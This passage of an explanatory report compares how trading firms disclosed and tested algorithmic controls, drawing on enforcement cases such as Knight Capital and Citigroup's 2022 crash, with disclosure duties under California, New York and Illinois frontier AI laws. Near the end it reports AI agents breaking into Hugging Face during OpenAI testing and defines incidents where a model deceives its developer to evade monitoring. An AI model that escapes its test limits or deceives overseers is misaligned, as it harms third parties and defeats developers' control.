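Enforcement cases make the rules look less effective than they are, because people outside a firm rarely hear about faults caught before release. Suppose firms' tests catch 95 of every 100 faults, and programmers fix them. Of the five that reach the market, perhaps one does enough damage for a regulator to investigate. Judging testing by that case alone would leave out the 95 faults it caught.

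To measure the rules' effect, a researcher would need to know how many failures would have happened without them, and nobody knows that. ESMA wants firms to count how often each limit triggers. Those counts would help a little if supervisors collected them, although some of the blocked orders would have been harmless.

Two bad cases therefore can't prove that the rules failed overall. They can show why a review missed a particular fault and whether similar reviews would probably miss it too. In the Citigroup case, investigators also worked out how much of the order each control stopped, so we know some of what the controls prevented.

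### The old code on Knight's eighth server

Knight accounted for about 10 percent of trading in listed US shares. One of its main systems was a router called SMARS, which received parent orders from other parts of the firm and sent child orders to exchanges. The SEC reconstructed the failure in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. While Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the function once the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code. Power Peg could then no longer detect when an order was complete, but Knight did not retest the function after the change.

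In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the installation.

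The exchange's programme started on 1 August. From about 8:01 am, a Knight system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for over half the trading.

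Staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and Power Peg then started running on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The same kind of control would have caught a similar fault in the Amsterdam firm's selling routine.

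Ordinary testing before release would probably not have caught the fault, because the new code worked on the seven servers that received it. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event, and a retest of Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter. An inventory of the algorithms in use might well have missed Power Peg too, since Knight had regarded it as discontinued for nine years.

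### What Knight's reviews looked at

Before the Market Access Rule's first compliance date in July 2011, Knight's compliance department assessed the firm's controls with business and technology staff and concluded that Knight complied. The SEC found that they had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, and had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

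Knight had several checks on orders before they reached SMARS. The 212 customer orders were genuine, so the checks rightly let them through. The errors arose inside the router, after the last adequate check. A fully accurate list of existing controls could still have failed to show that gap, because the missing control would not have been on it.

Knight's written description of its controls was not accurate either. An early version left out a trading group that produced a large share of the firm's orders. Knight did not add its market-making desk until July 2012, almost a year after the deadline, even though that desk had made erroneous trades in the previous months. Reviewers spent considerable time correcting the description before they could evaluate anything. They also disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only confirm that the controls existed.

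Knight's position limits had a similar weakness. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any control that could stop orders. Its main monitoring tool produced no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to watch the screen and know the limits by heart. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but could not quickly work out where they came from.

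Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when its market-making desk accidentally used data from a weekend test to produce live quotes on the Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist. It did not consider whether other systems could also send erroneous orders, and the SEC criticised it for guarding only against a repeat of the same problem.

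### The chief executive's certification

In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a yearly certification stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC held that this did not meet the rule, because a firm can have such processes even if its controls do not comply.

According to the SEC, the wording was an unintentional drafting error, and the chief executive believed the document certified compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certifications in a report with a similar error, and they also believed Knight complied.

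Correct wording would probably not have changed what happened on 1 August. The chief executive relied on senior staff, whose confidence was based on reviews that had never covered a malfunction in the router. The signature made a named person answerable for the firm's controls but added no information about them. Nine people signed without correcting the wording, which suggests that they treated the exercise as routine.

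Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). It had lost almost 40 times as much in the failure, so the risk of such a loss was already a much stronger financial reason to prevent failures than the penalty. The settlement also required an independent consultant to review how Knight developed software and controlled its orders, and send a report to the SEC and Knight at the same time.

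### Citigroup's $444 billion order

Ten years later, European firms had far more detailed duties than Knight had. Citigroup's London business was subject to the algorithmic trading rules of both the FCA and the PRA. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, one of its traders wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to offset a client's trade.

The order system let traders enter either the dollar value of a basket or the number of index units in it. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a $444 billion basket of 349 orders.

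The trader then checked the value in a field that used prices from an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the system used a price of minus 1 and displayed minus 58 million. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total.

The order then met a series of automatic checks and warnings:

| Check | Could the trader override it? | Value stopped |
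|---|---|---|
| Soft blocks, in a list of 711 warnings | Yes | None |
| Hard blocks on individual orders | No | $248 billion |
| Confirmation box showing about $196 billion | Yes | None |
| Checks on entry to the algorithmic trading system | No | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions once selling had begun | No | $163 billion |

The trader could see only 18 of the 711 warnings without scrolling, and the system did not require scrolling. One click on "Override soft warnings" dismissed all the soft blocks. The entry checks stopped $7 billion of orders partly by luck, because they rejected orders that had missing data or were for markets closed for the holiday.

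A trading algorithm received the remaining orders and began selling in small pieces meant to be spread over the whole day. At 9:07 the trader checked a risk system, saw a large and growing short position, and went back to find the error. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10, about 15 minutes after entering it.

By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen to just over 4 percent below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million. Europeans remember the episode as the Nordic flash crash.

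Citigroup sold about 0.3 percent of the mistaken basket, so the controls that the trader could not override prevented a much worse crash. The algorithm also limited the damage by selling slowly. It behaved as Citigroup expected, and testing it alone would not have revealed a fault, because the mistake was in the instruction it received.

### Limits that existed on paper

London did have a soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million in total, and the mistaken order triggered it. But the missing data feed prevented the system from calculating the total, so the warning read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". "Wave notional" is the bank's term for a basket's total value. The trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list of 711 messages to read it.

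Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the value of baskets since May 2013, but the bank had never introduced one in London. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled the entire order. So would a limit on each order's size relative to the average daily trading in that share. London had a hard block of this kind for orders sent straight to exchanges, but not for those sent through its algorithms.

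Other limits were too loose. The hard block on individual orders was set at $2 billion, so an order to sell $1.9 billion of one company's shares could pass. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved a set percentage from its price when the order arrived. Staff had raised that percentage from 5 to 15 in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing, and nobody reviewed it until after the crash. The control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that a 5 percent limit would have suspended more.

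Monitoring staff also missed the order. The team that usually watched these trades was on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it should have shown, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, received no reply, and followed up four hours later.

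### What the bank and its supervisor already knew

Knight's reviews had missed its main weakness, but Citigroup's had found several of those that mattered in its 2022 trading failure. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody in the region checked whether traders were right to override soft blocks, and warned that erroneous orders could disrupt a market. That November, auditors examined 31 controls on the desk that sent the 2022 order and judged only 61 percent of them effective.

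The PRA had also repeatedly criticised the bank's controls since 2018. In August 2020 it asked firms for a detailed self-assessment of their trading controls, separate from the yearly one under RTS 6. Citigroup replied in March 2021, admitting weaknesses on all 11 issues the PRA had raised and listing 59 actions to fix them.

The self-assessment was therefore fairly candid, but the PRA replied in January 2022 that it left out some points the regulator had specifically raised, such as measuring how far the bank's preventive controls were automated. The crash came about three months later, while the bank was still carrying out improvements. Citigroup fixed a significant majority of the problems its auditors and compliance reviewers found between 2018 and 2022, but not all the ones that mattered in the 2 May crash.

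The bank's records of its own limits were also unreliable. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed one limit in a system for quoting prices to clients about 985 times without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Of those changes, 31 raised the limit. An outside review in 2022 found that the inventory of controls gave the wrong figure for one limit and omitted two controls in the order system.

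A control can also stop working soon after a review has confirmed that it works. In January 2021, staff asked for some checks in Citigroup's order router to be switched off because another system already performed them. A software bug also disabled a separate control against duplicate orders. The bank did not discover this until May, when a single client order led the router to send over a million child orders, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed before Citigroup's monitoring staff, who received no alert because the control that would have sent it was disabled.

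An inventory drawn up in December 2020 would have listed the duplicate-order control correctly but been out of date a month later. A yearly review cannot catch such a change quickly. The PRA also found that Citigroup tested its controls within each system but never sent a trial order all the way from the trader's screen to the exchange, a test that could have exposed gaps between systems.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the regulator.

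### Two algorithms in a loop

The 2019 surge of messages in Eurodollar futures, which Behnam cited in defence of Regulation AT, could have happened without a fault in any single firm's program. Trading itself had not increased. *Futures Exchange Reins In Runaway Trading Algorithms* (Osipovich, 2019), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the messages strained traders' systems and led to complaints to the exchange, CME.

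The cause was a standoff between two firms whose algorithms each tried to be the biggest in the market, according to a summary by ForexLive (2019). According to a passage quoted in a forum thread started by ETJ (2019), in *Futures Exchange Reins In Runaway Trading Algorithms*, Emergent had set its algorithm always to show the largest quote, and so had its rival. If Emergent quoted 2,000 contracts, the rival quoted 2,010 a split second later. The two kept raising their quote sizes until they reached the maximum, then dropped back and started again, several times a second. On one Friday, CME's interest-rate futures generated more than half a billion messages, compared with a daily average of about 50 million.

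Each firm could have tested its algorithm thoroughly and found that it worked as intended. The loop appeared only when two programs with the same aim interacted, so a test would have had to include a simulated rival that followed the same rule to reveal it. CME could see the problem because it received both firms' messages. The surge subsided on the Monday after CME announced its higher penalties. A CME spokeswoman, quoted by the Daily Maverick (2019), said the change had already had "a positive impact".

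CME had acted only after two months of rising traffic. Exchanges had also dealt with earlier malfunctions, according to the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2020). In one case, CME's parent company fined a firm in 2014 after the firm sent more than 27,000 messages in under two seconds and one of the exchange's gateways failed.

In March 2020 another exchange in the group, NYMEX, fined a member after one of the member's safeguards malfunctioned. The software was supposed to disconnect after a certain number of cancelled orders, but the fault flooded the exchange with messages for a minute and delayed other traders by more than a second. That software would have appeared as a protection on a list of the member's controls.

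### What changed afterwards

Citigroup tightened its limits within two weeks of the crash. It cut the hard block on individual orders from $2 billion to $250 million, returned the price control to 5 percent, and extended the hard block based on average trading volume to orders sent through its algorithms. It also gave London the hard block on baskets that had been missing, set at $4 billion as in New York.

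That last limit would have stopped the $444 billion order, but it is almost 70 times the size of the trade the London desk intended. A mistaken $3 billion basket would pass it, leaving only the other new limits to catch the error. They probably would in many cases, because a basket that large would often contain individual orders above $250 million or far above a share's normal trading volume.

In July 2022 the PRA required a review by an outside expert. The expert found that the bank had taken positive steps to prevent a similar incident, but that its testing was inadequate and some controls used elsewhere in the bank had not applied to the London desk. Linklaters advised other firms to test the flow of orders across all their systems, from first entry to final booking, and to make sure someone competent covers for monitoring staff on leave. The law firm regarded the advice on testing as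 new or more detailed than earlier guidance.

Banks still have similar problems. The FCA's *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026), updated on 2 November, lists algorithmic trading controls as a key area for making firms and markets more resilient. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* that the regulator had found failures that led to undetected gaps in monitoring and to unintended trading positions. Citigroup had experienced both. The software bug in 2021 left its monitoring staff without alerts for four months, and the typing error a year later left it with a large position it had not meant to take.

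## How did firms game or weaken the disclosures?

Citigroup told its supervisor about many of its weaknesses before the 2022 crash. Other firms described their algorithms and controls too favourably, or may have left some algorithms out of their filings. Few seem to have intended to deceive anyone, but most of these practices weaken disclosure just as much when they are careless as when they are deliberate.

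The evidence is uneven. US enforcement cases document trading limits set too high to work, certifications made without checks, and algorithms that did not match what firms had told clients. Most of the firms and executives settled without admitting or denying the findings. European supervisors have reported vague and incomplete documents without naming the firms. The main source on how firms might exploit definitions is ESMA's 2026 briefing, which warns of what firms "may" do but gives no cases.

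### A click before every order

MiFID II's algorithmic trading rules cover trading with "limited or no human intervention". A firm could argue that its trading falls outside the rules because a trader approves each order, even if a program picks the share, price and quantity and the trader only presses a button. At 600 orders in an eight-hour day, the trader would have 48 seconds for each and could check very little. If the argument worked, the firm would not have to notify its supervisor, test the program under RTS 6 or write a yearly self-assessment.

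ESMA rejects the argument. It also treats using a router as algorithmic trading if the router both chooses the exchange and splits orders.

The definition of algorithmic trading still left room for honest disagreement. When ESMA consulted the industry before its 2021 review, some respondents asked it to clarify whether actively watching trading in real time counts for more than monitoring it passively. Others wanted to exempt market-making programs or programs that only execute orders. A slight majority preferred to leave the definition unchanged.

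ESMA names no firm that used the click argument, so it remains a risk rather than a proven practice. A firm could have made the argument in good faith before ESMA issued its guidance. The argument would mainly let a firm avoid the paperwork and testing, because ESMA expects even firms that do no algorithmic trading to have controls against erroneous orders, under the general rules for investment firms.

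### One strategy or 6,000

Until 2026 firms had no common definition of a strategy, so they could choose how many to report and test. For example, a firm that ran 40 decision rules, such as "quote wider prices when volatility doubles", on 50 shares at three exchanges could have counted them as 40 strategies or as 6,000.

| Strategies reported | How the firm counts | What the supervisor receives |
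|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the rules together make markets | One general description |
| 40 | Each rule is a strategy, wherever it runs | 40 descriptions |
| 6,000 | Each rule on each share at each exchange (40 × 50 × 3) | 6,000 nearly identical entries |

If the firm reports one strategy, the supervisor may never learn about the rule that causes trouble, and the firm can easily call a change to that rule minor because it alters only a fortieth of the logic. If the firm reports 6,000 entries, an official who spends 15 minutes on each needs 1,500 hours, or more than 37 working weeks, to read them.

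Fragmenting also creates work for the firm, because a change to one rule affects 150 of the 6,000 strategies, and the firm would have to test each of them or justify testing only a sample. The rules therefore probably give firms more reason to define too few strategies than too many.

ESMA's 2026 definition narrows the choice by tying each strategy to a trading aim. If 25 of the 40 rules are for market making and 15 are for finding price differences between exchanges, the natural count is two strategies. But ESMA adds that an aim may be specific to an instrument or an exchange, so a firm could still defend a much higher number.

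Algorithm identifiers offer a partial check because a supervisor can count the codes in the exchanges' order records without asking the firm. A firm that reports 6,000 strategies while its orders carry 40 codes would need to explain the discrepancy.

ESMA presents both kinds of miscounting as risks, and without a shared definition, a firm could have arrived at any of the three numbers in good faith.

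### Twenty small changes

Because RTS 6 does not define a material change, a firm could decide to retest only if a setting moves by more than 5 percent in a single change. Suppose its market-making algorithm may hold up to 10,000 shares, and the trading team raises that limit by 2 percent every two weeks. After 20 increases, the limit would be about 14,859 shares, 49 percent higher than at the start, and the firm would not have retested the algorithm.

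The gap comes from comparing each version with the one just before it. If the firm instead compared each version with the last one it tested, the third change would trigger a retest, because the limit would then be 6.1 percent above the tested figure. Over all 20 changes, the firm would retest six times.

Counting the changes would not show how far a limit has moved. A firm that responds to market conditions by raising a limit 2 percent ten times and cutting it 2 percent ten times ends up 0.4 percent below where it started. A percentage trigger also measures only the size of an edit, and some small edits have large effects, for instance if the new limit lets the program hold more shares than it could sell on a bad day.

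ESMA warns about recalibrations that go "uncontrolled or unchecked", which suggests neglect more than a plan, and it cites no case. The PRA's expectation about split changes covers deliberate conduct.

Supervisors have found weak controls that could let material changes to trading algorithms escape testing. In 2018 the FCA described firms that reviewed changes ad hoc, with no formal process for spotting material ones. In 2025 it still found some firms that had not clearly documented what counts as a material change and whose boards received no information about new releases. Without a written definition, even a firm's own staff can't tell whether a material change escaped testing.

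### Documents that cannot be checked

Some weak disclosures are accurate but too vague to check easily. A firm might write that it "tests all algorithms under stressed conditions". It could instead write that it replayed a day when a share's price fell 8 percent, and that the program ended the test holding 3,400 shares, against a limit of 5,000. A supervisor could then ask for the records of that test and compare them with the claim.

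Supervisors reported that some firms skipped subjects or stated that they complied without giving details, which weakened their disclosures. The FCA also found self-assessments that did not refer to the firm's key policies, so a reader could not trace a claim back to the procedure behind it. British firms must provide a description of their strategies within 14 days of a request, and a firm that has only generic descriptions will probably send those.

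The FCA did not explain the omissions. Small compliance teams and unclear expectations could account for many of them. Some firms may also have stayed vague to avoid penalties. Gorelick had a similar concern about Regulation AT, fearing that detailed policies would lead to penalties.

Many self-assessments also rely on vendors' claims about their own testing. Respondents to ESMA's consultation said that even if a contract obliges an unregulated supplier to test its algorithms, the customer may struggle to verify that it did. The supplier's intellectual property rights can prevent the customer from getting the code and data needed for proper tests. Respondents also said that vendors often check their algorithms with their own software, and that an independent program should double-check the results. A trading firm that relies on such a vendor can honestly report that the algorithm passed its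 tests without knowing what they were. Some firms had to build special versions of their software for certification tests.

ESMA also warns that software from an outside provider may contain algorithms that the trading firm has not recognised, and those would be missing from its inventory.

### Limits too high to stop anything

Merrill Lynch, the brokerage arm of Bank of America, chose four automatic checks to comply with the US Market Access Rule. They covered an order's number of shares, value and price, and whether it duplicated another order. Someone who read only a list of these controls would have found little to object to.

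Merrill Lynch set its trading limits too high. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), one limit allowed 5 million shares per order in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could equal about 63 days of normal trading. Other limits were as high as 25 million shares.

Merrill caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a legal commentary, describes two of the mistakes that caused them. In September 2012 a trader sent an order for 200,000 Tyco shares to the market at once, although the customer wanted it spread over the day, and the price rose 4 percent in under two seconds. In April 2013 Merrill used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 Qualys shares, and the price fell by more than 99 percent.

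The best-documented case is Anadarko Petroleum, on 17 May 2013. With less than a minute of trading left, a Merrill trader entered an order to sell 400,000 shares, about 12 percent of a normal day's volume. The trader worried that part of the order was stuck in the system, so he or she entered another for 150,000 shares and set the algorithm to sell aggressively. The price dropped from $90.24 to one cent in the last second of the day, according to the exchanges' joint announcement, *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (ICE, 2016). The exchanges had to cancel the worst trades.

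Merrill reviewed its controls periodically. The reviewers correctly found that the controls worked as expected, but did not ask whether the limits were low enough to stop a mistake. Senior managers of the business units, who earned money from large orders, had chosen many of those limits.

The exchanges found that some of Merrill's written descriptions of its controls were incomplete or inaccurate. They had better evidence about the controls from Merrill's more than 200 requests to cancel clearly erroneous trades between July 2011 and October 2014.

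The case shows that a firm can have every listed control and still have little protection. It does not show that Merrill set the limits high to get around the rule. The SEC said that the firm had failed to evaluate its controls adequately "despite multiple red flags". A broker has an ordinary reason to set high limits, since each blocked order may annoy a client who really wanted to trade that much. A single fixed limit also works badly across different stocks. Five million shares is about a day and a half of trading in Anadarko, but months of trading in the smaller stock.

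After the investigation began, Merrill cut its 25-million-share limits to 50,000 shares. The lower limit would have blocked all four orders described here, but it would also have blocked legitimate orders on some desks. Merrill paid the SEC $12.5 million, then the largest penalty under the rule, and paid the exchanges $3 million.

### Signatures with nothing behind them

Merrill's yearly certifications in 2013 and 2014 also violated the Market Access Rule. The clearest case of certifying without testing comes from Wilson-Davis, a small broker in Utah. The SEC's *In the Matter of Byron B. Barkley and Paul N. Davis* (2016) describes how the firm's documents relied on one another for support, without any testing.

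Paul Davis, the chief executive, signed a certification each year from 2012 to 2014. He was not familiar with the rule, did not know who at the firm was responsible for it, and made no reasonable inquiries about the yearly review. He certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying with various rules, the same flaw for which the SEC faulted Knight Capital in 2013. In 2014 the firm added "Market Access Controls" to the list of rules, but Davis still did not certify that the controls complied.

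Wilson-Davis's yearly review was largely a checklist with an entry for testing these controls. An assistant to the head trader signed it without testing anything for the firm's own traders. The firm claimed in its procedures manual that it "or its clearing firm" had controls to block erroneous orders and orders above its capital limits, but its own traders had only a warning on single orders over 9,999 shares. The firm cleared these trades itself, so the mention of a clearing firm may have come from a template.

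The firm then used the chief executive's certifications as part of its evidence of compliance. A supervisor who asked only for paperwork would have received a manual, a signed checklist and a signed certification, all consistent with one another.

According to the SEC (2016), Davis was the first chief executive of a broker it had charged with violating the certification requirement. He paid $25,000. The firm at first contested its own case, but a later SEC order made similar findings against it. The SEC found that Davis "knew, or should have known" that the controls were insufficient, a standard which carelessness is enough to satisfy. Nothing in the order suggests that he had tested the controls, found them inadequate and signed the certification anyway.

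### Algorithms that did something else

Citadel Securities handles orders that small investors place with their brokers, either trading against the orders itself or trying to fill them on the market. Between late 2007 and January 2010, it told some of those brokers that a market order would trade "at the best offer (bid) price currently available in the marketplace". The SEC (2017) found that two of Citadel's algorithms worked differently.

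Both algorithms exploited differences between two sources of prices. The official feed combines the best quotes from all the exchanges, and in early 2010 this took four to five milliseconds on average. Citadel Securities also bought feeds directly from exchanges. These arrived sooner and included quotes for fewer than 100 shares, which the official feed left out.

When a direct feed showed a better price for the customer than the official one, FastFill filled the order immediately using the official price. For example, if a customer wanted to buy when the official price was $10.01 and a direct feed showed $10.00, FastFill used $10.01. The firm often added a small discount, but frequently not enough to make up the difference.

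SmartProvide acted in the opposite case. If the official price was $10.01 and a direct feed showed $10.02, the algorithm bid $10.00 on the market and waited one to five seconds instead of buying at $10.01. About 18 percent of the shares traded this way, saving those customers at least a cent a share. Some of the other customers paid more than they would have without the wait.

In the firm's favour, it filled orders at the official best price or better whenever it traded against them itself. FastFill filled whole orders at that price even if fewer shares were on offer in the market. This helped many larger orders, but many smaller orders did worse. Together the two algorithms handled only about 0.6 percent of the firm's order flow.

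The dispute was over what "best price" meant. A broker could take it to mean the official price, which these customers usually received, but the SEC took it to mean the best price that Citadel Securities itself could see. On the SEC's reading, the description was inaccurate for customers whose orders reached FastFill or SmartProvide, and they could not tell this from a general statement about order handling.

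Citadel Securities designed the algorithms deliberately, but the SEC needed to show only that the firm had been negligent in making the statements, and it did not find an intent to mislead. The firm paid about $22.7 million, including a $16 million penalty, seven years after the last of the statements. Levinson, reporting for Reuters, thought the case was the first time a regulator had acted against latency arbitrage, in which a firm profits from seeing price changes before others do.

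Citadel Securities' misleading description to clients did not mention the conditions that triggered the two algorithms. Supervisors face the same difficulty when they read a firm's summary of its strategies. An inventory entry stating when one of the algorithms, FastFill, acted and which price it used would have contradicted the description.

### The firms' side

Firms reasonably object to more detailed disclosure on the grounds that a firm with one simple program shouldn't have to write as much as a bank with hundreds. ESMA considered making this principle more explicit in the rules but decided against it, because that would require defining "complex algorithm", and the technology changes too fast for a definition to last.

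Respondents told ESMA that the algorithms used to trade shares and bonds differ so much that a more specific definition could cause confusion. Conformance tests vary by exchange, so two firms may describe their tests differently because they trade on different exchanges. The FCA accepted in 2018 that finding every algorithm is a significant challenge, particularly for larger firms, and that what counts as a material change can vary with the type of firm or algorithm.

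Trade secrets are a stronger reason for withholding some facts than others. A precise account of how a program sets its prices could help a rival. But a supervisor would learn almost nothing about the strategy from an order limit of 5 million shares, which was the figure that mattered in Merrill's case.

Firms do not necessarily see supervisors' criticism as unfair. The FCA's 2025 review drew a negative response in the press, but the law firm Ashurst thought many considered most of it reasonable, or at least expected.

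### What made the methods possible, and the fixes so far

| Method | What made it possible | What supervisors have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on a human click | "Limited" intervention has no exact meaning | ESMA's guidance that approval by a person does not matter |
| Miscounting strategies | MiFID II does not define a strategy | ESMA's 2026 definition |
| Accumulating small changes | Firms define "material" themselves | A broad ESMA definition, and the PRA's expectation against splitting changes |
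| Bare or incomplete documents | Firms choose the format, and few authorities read the results | ESMA's article-by-article format, and the FCA's individual feedback and attestations |
| Relying on a vendor's word | Vendors guard their code and are mostly outside the rules | ESMA's advice on contract terms |
| Setting limits too high | Business managers set them, and reviewers checked only that they worked | SEC penalties, and ESMA's advice to involve risk and compliance staff and count how often limits trigger |
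| Signing without checking | A signature needs no evidence attached | The SEC's charge against a chief executive |
| Misdescribing algorithms | Clients could not see how their orders were handled | An SEC penalty |

ESMA's fixes are recent and not binding. Some British firms search for wrongly classified changes, which is the most direct way to address small changes that add up, but these searches work only if they compare the current version with the last one tested.

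Enforcement is more forceful, but it comes late and affects one firm at a time. Merrill cut its limits only after the SEC began to investigate. Six years after Merrill settled, Citigroup's London desk still had a $2 billion limit on individual orders, eight times the $250 million limit Merrill had set for most of its institutional share orders.

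## What must frontier AI developers disclose today?

Frontier AI developers have to publish much more than trading firms do. A trading firm normally shares its limits, tests and self-assessment only with its supervisor, so outsiders learned of Merrill Lynch's 5-million-share limit only after an investigation. California requires the largest AI developers to publish on their websites a safety framework and a report on each new model. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027, Illinois is phasing in similar duties, and the EU has its own rules.

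### Which developers the state laws cover

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, after Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 is "very light-touch" and centred on transparency.

The law covers developers whose models took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Operations used for later refinement count toward the total, so a developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning is covered.

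Most of SB 53's duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with ample investment but only $400 million in revenue could build one of the world's strongest models without taking on the heavier duties. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but the law's penalties apply only to large developers.

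New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. New York first defined large developers by computing power but switched to revenue when it amended its law, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The CFTC could have checked its proposed threshold of 20,000 contracts a day against its own trading data, but a state has no such data on training runs. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether someone other than the developer could verify them.

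### What the developer publishes and what only the state sees

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue uses a new model internally from January 2027 and releases it to customers on 1 June.

The developer need not tell the public about the model until June. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. In New York, the developer can use a different schedule only if the authority agrees. Both states keep the summaries confidential and exempt them from public records requests.

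"Catastrophic risk" covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

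By 1 June the developer must publish a transparency report on the model. Any covered developer must state the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card with this information is enough. Illinois will also require the summaries in a machine-readable format.

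The safety framework covers the whole company and has ten parts. It must explain, among other things, how the developer sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, decides on release, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and handles risks from internal use. The developer reviews the framework every year and must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

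California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Neither state prescribes a test or sets a threshold, and RTS 6 similarly lists no scenarios for behavioural testing.

A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own framework. That makes published promises enforceable but encourages vague ones, which was Gorelick's objection to the 2015 version of Regulation AT. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a vague statement is unlikely to be provably false, and statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

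The developer can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

An updated model needs a new report if the developer has "substantially modified" it. The framework has to explain how the developer decides this, so each company writes its own definition, as trading firms do for a material change. In both cases, small updates could add up without being reported.

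### Incidents that developers must report

In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

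The definition leaves out many incidents. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but such a risk must involve more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. A developer would not have to report a break-in that exposed data but hurt nobody unless it fit this last category.

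In July 2026 about 700 AI agents (systems that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing their cybersecurity skills. Hugging Face published its findings, OpenAI issued a report on 26 August, and METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published an investigation the same month. Four non-profits sued five developers on 12 November. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI took days to discover the attack. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity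 failures* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its inquiries, according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. OpenAI said it was isolating its tests more strictly and monitoring them more closely. The state's suit relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, and the remedies that Xinhua lists do not include SB 53's penalties.

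### Penalties, company filings and audits

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit from 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and, for incidents, also the attorney general |
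| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
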